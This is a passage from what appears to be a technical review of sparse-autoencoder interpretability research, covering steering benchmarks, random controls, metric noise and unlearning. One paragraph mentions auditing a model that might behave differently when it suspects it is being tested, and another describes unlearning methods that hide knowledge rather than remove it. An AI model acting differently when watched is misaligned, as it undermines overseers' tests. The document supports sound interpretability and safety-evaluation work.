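A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first rises by 1 when the concept is present, but also contains an unrelated quantity $n$ that varies from text to text. The second contains only $n$. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, which cancels $n$, so its direction is $(1, -1)$. Difference-in-means finds $(1, 0)$, because $n$ averages out over many examples. The probe's direction is better for detection, but adding it to an activation also lowers the second number, which has nothing to do with the concept,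 and so disturbs whatever the model uses that number for. Jørgensen and Hansen give a similar reason for taking an SAE's steering directions from its decoder rather than its encoder.

The probe's poor result may also come partly from tuning. Wu and colleagues chose the training settings for probes and ReFT-r1 by how well these methods detected concepts, then used the same directions for steering. A probe tuned for steering might have done better, though it would have to improve enormously to matter. For steering experiments, difference-in-means is a better low-compute baseline than a linear probe, because beating a linear probe is weak evidence that a method steers well.

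### Labels, strength and other complaints

Wu and colleagues anticipated the complaint about labels. They took their concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that displays public SAEs, where older language models had written most of the descriptions. Such descriptions tend to name particular words and miss more abstract concepts, which Wu and colleagues say is at least partly why the SAE performed poorly.

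In the reply about natural selection, the latent's label mentions positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences, but the steered text has participants, attendees, highlights and "a breakdown of the event". The latent looks more like one for write-ups of successful events. If so, steering produced what the latent represents, and the judge marked the text down because the label was slightly wrong. Anyone who chose this latent by its label would have had the same disappointing result, so the score is a fair measure of how well people could use the SAE at the time, but a less fair measure of what its dictionary contains.

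In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs with more interpretable latents tended to steer better, but only modestly, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of about 0.30. At that correlation, the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs would steer better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs.

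Steering results depend heavily on strength, because too low a strength has no effect and too high a strength ruins the text. Jørgensen and Hansen incorrectly write that Wu and colleagues used one strength for all latents in AxBench, and present their own choice of a separate strength for each latent as an improvement. Wu and colleagues say that they chose the strength independently for every concept. They tried 14 values on five instructions, kept the one with the highest score, and tested it on five other instructions. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, also use five instructions per concept to choose the strength, and don't list a shared strength among AxBench's faults.

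The real difference is the amount of data. Jørgensen and Hansen used 20 instructions for each latent and rotated them, so each choice of strength was based on 15 replies instead of AxBench's five. Suppose the best strength for some latent succeeds on 30% of replies. With five instructions, all five replies score zero 17% of the time, and this strength looks no better than a useless one. With 15, that happens about 0.5% of the time. AxBench therefore probably understates what SAEs can do at their best strength. It probably also understates difference-in-means and ReFT-r1, which went through the same search, so a better search wouldn't necessarily change how the three methods rank.

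Two other explanations seem weaker. For the smaller Gemma model, Wu and colleagues had to use SAEs trained on the base version, before instruction training, but the larger model had its own SAEs and its steering scores were no better. They also tested whether adding the latent's direction was the wrong operation. Anthropic's researchers usually clamp a latent instead, fixing it at a chosen value, but in AxBench clamping lowered the average score from 0.165 to 0.088.

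### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

People usually choose a latent by looking at the text that activates it. Arad and colleagues argue that this is the wrong way to choose one for steering, because a latent that responds to a concept does not necessarily make the model generate text about it. They separate input features, which track patterns in the model's input, from output features, which change the text it generates.

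Their test for an output feature needs no labelled data. They first multiply the latent's decoder column by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into word predictions. This technique, known as the logit lens, gives the 20 tokens that the latent seems to favour. Then they run the model on the neutral phrase "In my experience," with the latent turned up strongly, and look at whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest. If this token has probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, its weighted probability is

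$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p,$$

and the latent's output score is $P$ with the latent turned up minus $P$ without it.

A latent at layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B responds reliably to the word "primary" but has an output score of nearly zero. Turning it up a little did not change how the model continued "She saw a", and turning it up a lot produced "school school school". A latent for hair at layer 22 has an output score of 0.81, and turning it up made the same sentence continue with a girl in the crowd whose hair was a mess. The early layers contained mostly input features and the late ones mostly output features, and few latents were both. This fits AxBench's finding that choosing latents for detection did not improve steering. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a similar preliminary result, that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer.

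Arad and colleagues then reran the AxBench steering test on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only latents above a chosen output score. The table shows their results with the strictest filter, next to the published AxBench scores.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with the filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
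| LoRA, from AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| LoReFT, from AxBench | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Prompt, from AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a nearly threefold improvement, which brings SAEs to 91% of LoRA's score at layer 20 and 81% at layer 31. But much of the gain appeared before they filtered anything. Rerunning the test accounts for three quarters of the rise from 0.140 to 0.470 at layer 31, and a little under a third of the rise at layer 20. They suggest that the rerun may have scored higher because they drew different instructions or because the language model acting as judge is unstable. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge in place of GPT-4o mini. They also matched the instructions to the type of concept, so that a mathematical concept came with mathematical questions, which should make the concept easier to bring up naturally.

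The two papers also calculate the overall score differently. Wu and colleagues take the harmonic mean for each reply and then average over replies, while Arad and colleagues average each of the three ratings over the replies and then take the harmonic mean. For example, one steered reply might be all about the concept and ignore the question, with ratings $c = 2$, $i = 0$ and $f = 2$, and another might answer the question without the concept, with ratings 0, 2 and 2. Each reply has a harmonic mean of 0, so the AxBench score is 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2. Averaging first can never give a lower score on the same ratings, and it raises scores most for methods that often fail on one rating, as SAEs do. Arad and colleagues' SAE scores therefore shouldn't be compared with AxBench's LoRA scores, at least until someone computes both in the same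 way.

The comparison between filtered and unfiltered latents doesn't have this problem, since both rows use the same procedure. However, when the filter rejects a latent, it also removes its concept, so the filtered average covers only the remaining concepts, while the LoRA average covers all 500. This matters to someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept and can't swap it for an easier one. In a larger sample of latents from across the model, a threshold of 0.01 already removed about 60%, and the results above use a stricter threshold of 0.1.

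The filter is still useful in practice. It takes about six seconds per latent on one GPU and identifies in advance which latents are likely to work. A team could use SAE steering for those and a prompt for the rest. Checking whether this beats prompting for every concept would require the prompt's score on the concepts that passed the filter.

LoRA is also the weakest of the fine-tuning baselines. LoReFT, which trains a small edit to the activations instead of the weights, scored about 0.77 on the same model. Wu and colleagues could run full fine-tuning only on the smaller model and 20 concepts. It averaged 0.676, compared with 0.639 for LoRA on that model. By Marks's standard, a method that matches LoRA has not yet beaten fine-tuning.

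### Letting the SAE supply the concepts

Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) tried to fix the latents' labels. They ran posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects such as cooking, law and physics, through Gemma-2-9B and recorded how often each latent was active in each post. Users had tagged their posts with topics such as "baseball". Jørgensen and Hansen looked for latents whose activity predicted a tag, ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, removed latents with low output scores, and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs. They then steered with each latent and had a language model judge whether the reply included the tag's topic.

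The SAE's near-tie with LoRA held for several of the forums, and at layer 17 as well as layer 32, although the researchers had developed the method only on layer 32. They also tested 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia labels and got scores similar to those in AxBench, which suggests that the improvement comes from how they selected and labelled latents rather than from a more lenient setup.

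The comparison with LoRA is still unfair. Jørgensen and Hansen start from the dictionary and keep the topics it represents best, while the LoRA score comes from AxBench's 500 concepts, which nobody chose to suit LoRA. Suppose LoRA scores 1.0, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2 on four concepts, and an SAE scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 on the same four. LoRA is better on every concept, but if the SAE is scored only on its best two, it averages 0.85, while LoRA averages 0.6 over all four.

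Jørgensen and Hansen's prompting results suggest that the Stack Exchange tags were easier topics. When they reran the prompt baseline on these tags, its score also rose clearly above the AxBench figure. They suggest that Gemma understands a simple tag better than a typical Neuronpedia description. LoRA would probably have scored higher on the tags too. A fair test would fix the list of tags before anyone looks at the dictionary, train LoRA on posts with each tag, and use the same posts to pick a latent for the SAE method.

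Prompting is the only direct comparison, because it used the same tags and instructions as the SAE. Prompting scored higher overall, but on concept inclusion alone the SAE scored nearly as high, which it had not done with random latents. This is good evidence that the selected latents cause the model to write about the topics in their labels, but they damage the rest of the answer. For example, when asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, the model with a "China" latent turned up recommended the Forbidden City, and the answer scored zero.

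Removing the output-score filter changed these results only modestly, as did using less sparse SAEs. The filter result seems to conflict with that of Arad and colleagues, but their filter helped much less at layer 31 than at layer 20, so the results agree at least for late layers. Jørgensen and Hansen also tried the method on Llama-3.1-8B with public SAEs and could not get it to steer well, so the improvement has so far been shown only on Gemma 2.

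The judge also made some errors. Steered with a latent for ornithology, the model wrote a life of Walt Disney as a "mousey-looking bird" raised among finches and sparrows. The judge gave this reply 0 for concept inclusion. With a rating of 2, it would have scored 1.2 overall. In a small trial, Danish students rated some replies more generously than GPT-4o mini did, but there was no clear sign that the judge favours one method over another.

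### Whether prompting is a fair rival

In both replies, SAEs still perform well below prompting, so it matters whether prompting belongs in the comparison. Jørgensen and Hansen say the comparison can seem unfair because Gemma's developers trained it to follow instructions, whereas a steering vector pushes the model into a state that did not occur in training. They call steering "controlled damage" and expect prompting to remain hard to match.

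Prompting's reliance on instruction training isn't a reason to leave it out of the comparison when the goal is to change what a chatbot says. That training is already done for the user, as it is with a public SAE. Prompting was also tuned less than steering. GPT-4o mini wrote each prompt once from a short template, and Wu and colleagues report no search for a better one, whereas they tried every steering vector at 14 strengths.

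The other supervised methods also depend on prompting. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples when prompted to include the concept, so LoRA and ReFT-r1 learned to imitate the replies of a prompted model. It would be odd to treat these methods as fair baselines but exclude prompting, which generated their training data.

The objection is stronger as a criticism of the task. AxBench measures whether a model mentions a stated topic in an answer where it may not belong, and "mention this topic" is about the easiest instruction to put into words. For a latent about alcohol, one of the better SAE replies in Jørgensen and Hansen's collection gives the French for "good evening" and then warns about drinking too much, which scored 1.5. Few people want a model to do this. Wu and colleagues argue for steering because jailbreaks can get around prompts and further training can undo fine-tuning, but their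 experiments don't test whether steering works when someone tries to resist it. A test of that advantage would have the user ask the model to avoid the topic, and compare a steering vector with a prompt placed before the user's message.

Prompting is also a poor substitute for steering when reading the prompt could change the behavior being studied. In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 described earlier, researchers wanted to know how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Telling it that it is not being tested could easily make it more suspicious, whereas subtracting a direction adds no text for it to read. Prompting also works poorly on base models, which haven't learned to follow instructions. Outside such cases, a steering method that loses to a one-sentence prompt isn't yet a practical way to control a model. If the claim is only that a latent has the meaning its label gives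 it, the prompt matters less, and difference-in-means and a randomly chosen latent are more informative baselines.

### Individual neurons as a baseline

AxBench compares SAEs with trained directions but not with the model's own neurons, which need no extra training. In 2026 several groups went back to neurons, including Arora and Wu, who led AxBench. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents for tracing a model's computations.

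Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, work they did for Anthropic. A neuron in a model's feed-forward layers multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the activations that later layers read. The fixed vector can therefore serve as a steering vector, and the neuron's activation shows when it is active. Shone and Dunlap used either an AI agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output.

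The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Keyword and similarity search need no labels, so comparing the neurons with them shows whether the neurons add anything for a team without labelled data. The comparison with trained classifiers shows what that team would gain by labelling some. Prompting also needs no labels and is probably harder to beat, since it scored 0.929 in AxBench. But it takes more compute, because the monitored model already computes the neurons' activations when it processes the text.

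Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steer about as well as trained methods. The significance of this result depends on which trained methods were compared, since the trained directions in AxBench ranged from below the SAE to more than three times its score. But even a tie counts against SAEs, because a neuron has no training cost $F$ in the earlier cost formula. An SAE therefore has to steer better than the best neuron to justify its training cost.

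The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), suggests why neurons looked worse than they are. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both a question about password-cracking software and a question about the Gospels. The topics are unrelated, but the neuron adds the name "John" in both cases, for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist. Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. As with the latents that Arad and colleagues studied, a unit's output is a better guide for steering than the inputs that activate it.

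### Two tasks where the ranking changed

SAEs have done better at removing something from a model's output than at adding it. Before AxBench, Karvonen and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to stop a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) in generated code. Wu and colleagues cite this as an exception to the mixed record of SAE steering and describe the result as Pareto-optimal, meaning that no competing method blocked the expressions more effectively without doing more harm to the model's other abilities. The task may suit SAEs unusually well. Regular expressions look distinctive, so a latent can detect them precisely and the intervention can leave the rest of the program unchanged. A prompt that forbids them applies to everything the model writes and relies on the model to comply each time.

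Results on unlearning, which aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, reversed in a similar way. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) suppressed SAE latents related to biology and found that, when they targeted several topics at once, the side effects were at least as bad as those of an established fine-tuning method. Muhamed and colleagues (2025) suppressed latents only when a classifier built on the SAE flagged the input as being about the forbidden subject. Their method outperformed the leading fine-tuning methods and did less damage to the model's other abilities.

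The method's ranking changed when it gained a detector. Any intervention does less harm to ordinary text if it is switched off there, so the natural baseline is a linear probe that triggers a simple response, such as a refusal. Probes detect harmful requests well, so that baseline could be hard to beat.

Low scores on questions about the forbidden subject also don't prove that the knowledge is gone. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had gone through unlearning on a cybersecurity benchmark and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A comparison of unlearning methods should therefore include an equal effort to recover the knowledge from each model.

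## Comparisons among sparse autoencoders and with random controls

Most papers that introduce a new SAE design compare it only with other SAEs, on the assumption that test scores depend on what an SAE has learned. In 2025 and 2026, several groups checked this assumption by testing SAEs with random parts, SAEs trained on random models, and the same SAE several times.

### What SAEBench measures

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) assembled eight tests and ran them on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, with between 20 and 1,000 active at a time. They were trained on middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and of Pythia-160M, a much smaller model.

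Every chart also includes principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), treated as if they were latents. The table lists the other references.

| Test | What it measures | Other non-SAE reference |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text from the SAE's reconstructions | Original activations and zeros, which set the scale |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a latent's description predicts when it activates | Neurons and raw coordinates, for some SAEs |
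| Sparse probing | Accuracy of a classifier on one, two or five latents | The same number of raw coordinates |
| Feature absorption | How often a general latent stays silent because a more specific one replaces it | A linear probe, which defines the right answer |
| RAVEL | Whether an edit changes one fact and leaves related facts alone | A supervised editing method |
| Unlearning | Loss of dangerous biology knowledge with little other damage | None |
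| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few latents removes a classifier's bias | A classifier trained on the intended concept, which sets the scale |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing one class's latents harms only that class's classifier | None |

Some of these baselines are too weak to help a user decide whether to choose an SAE. In sparse probing on Gemma-2-2B, every SAE clearly beat a single raw activation coordinate, which reached an accuracy of 65%. But nobody with access to the activations would use just one coordinate. In a separate experiment on the larger Pythia-1B, a probe on the raw activations reached 94%. SCR automates Marks's SHIFT method and is run partly on the same biographies, but it omits the word-deletion baseline that rivalled SHIFT. The unlearning test has no fine-tuning baseline.

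The RAVEL reference is stronger. A good edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The supervised method scored 0.87, and two public SAEs that Chanin later tested scored about 0.70.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baselines beat SAEs on several of their tasks. They kept these tasks to cover a range of properties, which is reasonable for a suite meant to tell SAEs apart. *CE-Bench* (2025), a narrower suite, uses contrastive tests to evaluate how interpretable SAEs are.

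### What a ranking of SAEs can show

Here are invented accuracies for two SAE variants and a linear probe.

| Task | Variant A | Variant B | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text in French? | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Is the review positive? | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Is this person a nurse? | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

Variant B beats the other variant on every task, and a paper that reported only the two variants would be right to call it better. An engineer should still use the probe, which scores higher than both. Readers also need the probe's scores to see that B has closed about a third of the gap.

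Someone choosing between A and B needs SAEs that differ only in design. Karvonen and colleagues trained all their SAEs on the same text in the same order and targeted the same six sparsity levels. They recommend comparing designs at several levels, because many scores depend on sparsity and a design could otherwise score higher just by having more active latents. They did not equalize compute, so training the larger dictionaries took more.

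This kind of comparison revealed an advantage of Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries that must each reconstruct the activations on their own. These SAEs were slightly worse than the best designs at reconstruction but did best on five of the eight tests, at least at the usual levels of sparsity. Anyone who judged them by reconstruction alone might have abandoned the design. For most other designs, larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better but did worse on absorption and SCR.

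Comparing SAEs with each other can't reveal a problem they all share, or show that a test rewards something other than learning. Those problems call for a control that keeps the method's form but removes what it learned, similar to the random tags Hewitt and Liang used for probes.

### Sparse autoencoders on random models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced their weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. Another language model then described 100 latents from each SAE. The researchers scored each description with a test called fuzzing, in which a language model is given passages with some words marked and judges whether those words activate the latent.

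The scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped on the largest model, but the randomised versions did worse on the smallest models. As a check, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a fresh random vector in place of each word, and the scores fell to near chance. The scoring therefore depends on some structure in the activations, but that structure doesn't have to come from training.

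One possible source is the text itself. Suppose that an activation is $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are directions for different words and most entries of $z$ are zero. A random layer that multiplies by a matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of $z$ are active, so an SAE may still find them. Heap and colleagues show in toy models that random networks can preserve this structure and perhaps strengthen it, but they don't claim to know which effect explains their main result.

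They also measured how simple the latents were. If a share $p_i$ of a latent's total activation falls on token $i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A latent that responds only to "the" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as would be expected if latents there represent more abstract concepts. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Latents that detect single words are easy to describe, so they can get high interpretability scores without revealing anything the model has learned.

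Karvonen and colleagues replied with an experiment on Pythia-1B. SAEs trained on the real model did much better than SAEs trained on its random starting weights in sparse probing and SCR, but only slightly better in automated interpretability. They note that they scored descriptions by a different method, in which a language model picks out whole passages that activate the latent. The SAEs from the random model scored higher on TPP, but Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing TPP scores across models because the classifiers start from different accuracies.

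Their results support Heap and colleagues on interpretability scores but show that some tests with labelled concepts can detect training. Even a random model scores high on those tests. A probe on its raw activations reached 84%, so only ten points of the trained model's 94% depended on training. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models. Their paper's original title was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the new one emphasizes the metrics.

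### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE. They first tested ordinary SAEs on artificial activations. Each activation had 100 numbers and combined about 20 directions from a list of 3,200. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, matching the data, but nobody would know the right values for a real model.

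In the more realistic version of this test, some directions appeared far more often than others. All four SAE designs had an explained variance of about 0.71, where 1 is perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average activation. Yet BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, while TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents for every activation, recovered 43%.

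Almost all the directions the SAEs found were among the most common. In the distribution Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all appearances, so an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well and still miss most of the directions. This might not matter for detecting common topics, but it would be a serious problem in a search for rare, dangerous ones.

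When all 3,200 directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK closely matched only 3. The task was therefore solvable, so the other designs or their training caused the failure. TopK had no such advantage on real activations, where versions with random parts again performed nearly as well as the trained one.

Korznikov and colleagues made three controls for the tests on real activations. The frozen decoder has fixed random directions, which the encoder learns to use. The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move but keeps its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above. The frozen encoder has fixed random weights, so training can adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using whichever way of drawing random weights worked better for each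 control.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 in automated interpretability and the trained SAE scored 0.90. No single control matches trained SAEs on every test, so Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that their baselines do is a little too strong. The frozen decoder comes closest in probing but is far behind in editing, and the soft-frozen decoder ties in editing but is clearly worse in probing. Across two models and three layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three seeds, the remaining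 comparisons don't establish a tie.

The soft-frozen decoder also has more freedom than its limit suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has practically no chance of having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any particular concept. But a direction of length 1 that keeps a component of 0.8 along its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 along a new direction, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two unrelated directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 allows substantial learning. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces that component to 0.31. The editing score then fell to 0.681 and the one-latent probing score to 0.637, which are still surprisingly high for directions so close to random.

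Chanin, who co-wrote SAEBench, tried a stricter control. He gave an SAE random weights throughout and set its threshold so that it had as many active latents as a trained SAE from Gemma Scope. The random SAE scored 0.291 on editing, compared with 0.697 for the trained SAE, 0.694 on interpretability, compared with 0.790, and 0.744 on five-latent probing, compared with 0.858. If guessing scores 0.5 on probing, the random SAE achieved about two thirds of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing.

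Korznikov and colleagues suggest that in such a large dictionary some latents will match a concept by chance. A random direction that happens to point partly towards a concept will keep detecting it on new text, so testing on held-out examples does not remove this effect as it does the selection luck discussed earlier.

Chanin also shuffled a trained SAE's decoder, so each latent had the wrong direction. The editing score fell to 0.290, but the probing and interpretability scores stayed the same because those tests use only the encoder. A good probing score is therefore no evidence that a latent's direction is right for steering.

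These controls take little compute. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU for each SAE, so three controls would cost about 72 dollars at 2 dollars an hour. They are also worth adding to downstream experiments. If a trained SAE scores 0.90, a random one 0.88 and a linear probe 0.95, the comparison with the random SAE shows that training contributed little, and the engineer should use the probe because it scores highest. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, and don't reject SAEs as a method.

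### Which differences are larger than the noise

A small gap between two SAEs may come from random choices in the test. Chanin measured this by running the SAEBench tests five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with different random seeds. If a test's scores have a standard deviation of $s$, the smallest gap that a single run of each SAE can reliably show is

$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2}\; s \approx 3.93\,s$$

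The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores vary, and 2.776 is the usual 95% threshold when $s$ is estimated from only five runs.

| Test | Mean score | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Editing (RAVEL) | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| SAEBench probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
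| SAEBench probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

By this standard, the gap of 0.029 between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder in one-latent probing would be too small to trust from one run of each. The gap of 0.052 with five latents is more than four times the threshold. These thresholds don't include variation from retraining an SAE, but the five-latent gap is also about three standard errors when calculated from Korznikov and colleagues' seeds. Five-latent probing therefore distinguishes the trained SAE from its best random control. The interpretability gap of 0.02 is much less certain because it comes from a single run with 200 latents, while Chanin's threshold is for 1,000.

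Retraining with several seeds matters most when comparing small design changes. Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants that differed in one setting, with three seeds each. The variants differed by more than the noise on only seven of 34 scores, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other scores, including one-latent probing in SAEBench, a different variant won with each seed, so a paper that trained each variant once could have reported any of those winners.

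Repeating a test doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. On artificial activations, Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true directions, and it scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents removed, SCR and TPP scores both fell as SAEs trained for longer. Chanin recommends against using either test. This removes two of the five tests on which Matryoshka SAEs did best, leaving probing, editing and absorption, which Chanin didn't audit. Chanin's findings also make the high TPP scores of SAEs from a random model less puzzling.

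Interpretability scores are also noisy because they depend on which texts and language models the researchers use. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (July 2026) varied the collection of text, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the descriptions, and their wording. They tested SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B with four scoring methods. In every case, these choices together explained more of the variation in scores than the SAE's design did. For one scoring method on Pythia, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the design for less than 7%.

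To measure reliability, van der Ben and colleagues calculated the intraclass correlation:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance in scores between latents, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in the same latent's score when the researchers change something. An ICC near 1 means latents keep their scores. For whole-passage detection, the most stable method overall, the ICC on Pythia was 0.82 when they reworded the descriptions but only 0.18 when they drew new examples. For three of the four methods, the ten best latents from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as random lists would. Anyone who picks the "most interpretable" latents for steering should therefore first repeat the scoring with new examples.

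Comparing two SAEs' average scores can be fair even when the ICC is low. If each latent's score varies by 0.15 between draws, the average of 250 latents varies by only about 0.01, as long as the errors are independent. Heap and colleagues relied mainly on fuzzing, which van der Ben and colleagues found unreliable for individual latents under every change. Their result probably still holds, because they compared averages and got similar results with whole-passage detection.

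Changing the collection of text, by contrast, can shift many latents' scores in the same direction. On Pythia, the average score for one method ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across four collections. That difference of 0.14 is nearly nine times Chanin's threshold for automated interpretability, though the scoring methods differ. Van der Ben and colleagues nevertheless call such averages stable. Some of the difference may be real, since a latent for programming terms should behave differently on code and on Wikipedia. Either way, interpretability scores from papers that used different texts aren't comparable. A paper avoids this problem if it scores all its SAEs on the same texts with the same explainer.

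## Whether detecting known concepts is a fair test of a discovery method

Better controls make a score more reliable, but they don't show that the task suited the method. A commenter on the post by Smith and colleagues argued that detecting harmful intent was an unfair test for an SAE. The experimenter chooses a concept and fits a linear probe to examples of it, while the SAE learns its latents without anyone specifying the concept. The SAE computes those latents from the activations, so they can't carry more information about the concept than the activations do. The commenter reasoned that a linear probe is close to the ideal tool when the data is clean, so we should expect the SAE to lose. The result would then be weak evidence about whether an SAE can find concepts nobody thought to look for, which is the main reason to train one without labels.

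### Whether the probe had to win

An SAE is trained without concept labels, but an SAE probe is later trained on the same labels as a linear probe. The SAE's lack of labels is a good explanation for its poor detection score in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues when latents were chosen by their published descriptions. It is a weaker explanation for the results of Kantamneni and colleagues and of Smith and colleagues, who trained both kinds of probe on the same labelled examples.

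The point about information is correct. If $C$ is the concept, $h$ the activation and $z$ the latents, then

$$I(C; z) \le I(C; h)$$

where $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. But the inequality is about classifiers of any form, and a linear probe is a very restricted one. The commenter called the latents "basically linear", which overlooks the step that sets most of them to zero. Suppose an activation is a single number, and the concept is present when it is 2 or −2 and absent when it is 0. No linear probe can separate these cases, because its total at 0 is always halfway between its totals at 2 and −2. Two latents with the values $\max(0, h-1)$ and $\max(0, -h-1)$ can, since they add up to 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent.

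Similarly, in some of Barin-Pacela and colleagues' artificial experiments, a classifier on sparse codes beat a linear probe. Smith and colleagues had also predicted that SAE probes would generalize better than linear ones. The SAE probes could therefore have won, and their loss counts against that prediction.

The commenter also worried that the benchmark's concept might differ from the model's. Suppose the model represents "schmarmful intent", which has a correlation of 0.98 with harmful intent as the benchmark defines it. If both are yes-or-no and equally common, they disagree on 1% of prompts. An SAE probe that relied on this latent would get those prompts wrong, even though the latent described the model correctly. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt. That would remove the mismatch, because the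 labels would come from the model's own replies. The linear probe would keep its advantage, though, since anyone can train one on refusals too. Gallifant and colleagues ran a related test, predicting whether Gemma would answer correctly. SAE classifiers generally did better there, and the test would be worth repeating with a probe that reads every token.

### The exchange of March 2025

Several researchers argued about the same question on X when the post appeared, and Marks copied the exchange into its comments. Tom McGrath, of the interpretability company Goodfire, was confused by the team's conclusions. McGrath prefers the term "interpreter models" to SAEs, because it specifies the goal but not the method, and thinks unsupervised learning is the only way to learn something new. Neel Nanda replied that people had hoped for more: that SAEs would find unexpected concepts, represent them crisply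 and ideally break activations down completely. The probing experiments tested whether the representations were crisp and complete. Nanda still considered finding unexpected concepts promising, but thought it was a weaker claim on its own.

Marks disagreed that sparse probing tests even crispness or completeness. Even a perfect SAE, with every latent understandable and nothing missing, might not produce probes that generalize much better than linear ones. On this view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which isn't specific to SAEs. For example, suppose harmful intent involves two hundred concepts, such as forgery, poison and stalking, and a perfect SAE has a latent for each. A classifier restricted to twenty latents would miss many unfamiliar requests, while a linear probe could draw on all two hundred.

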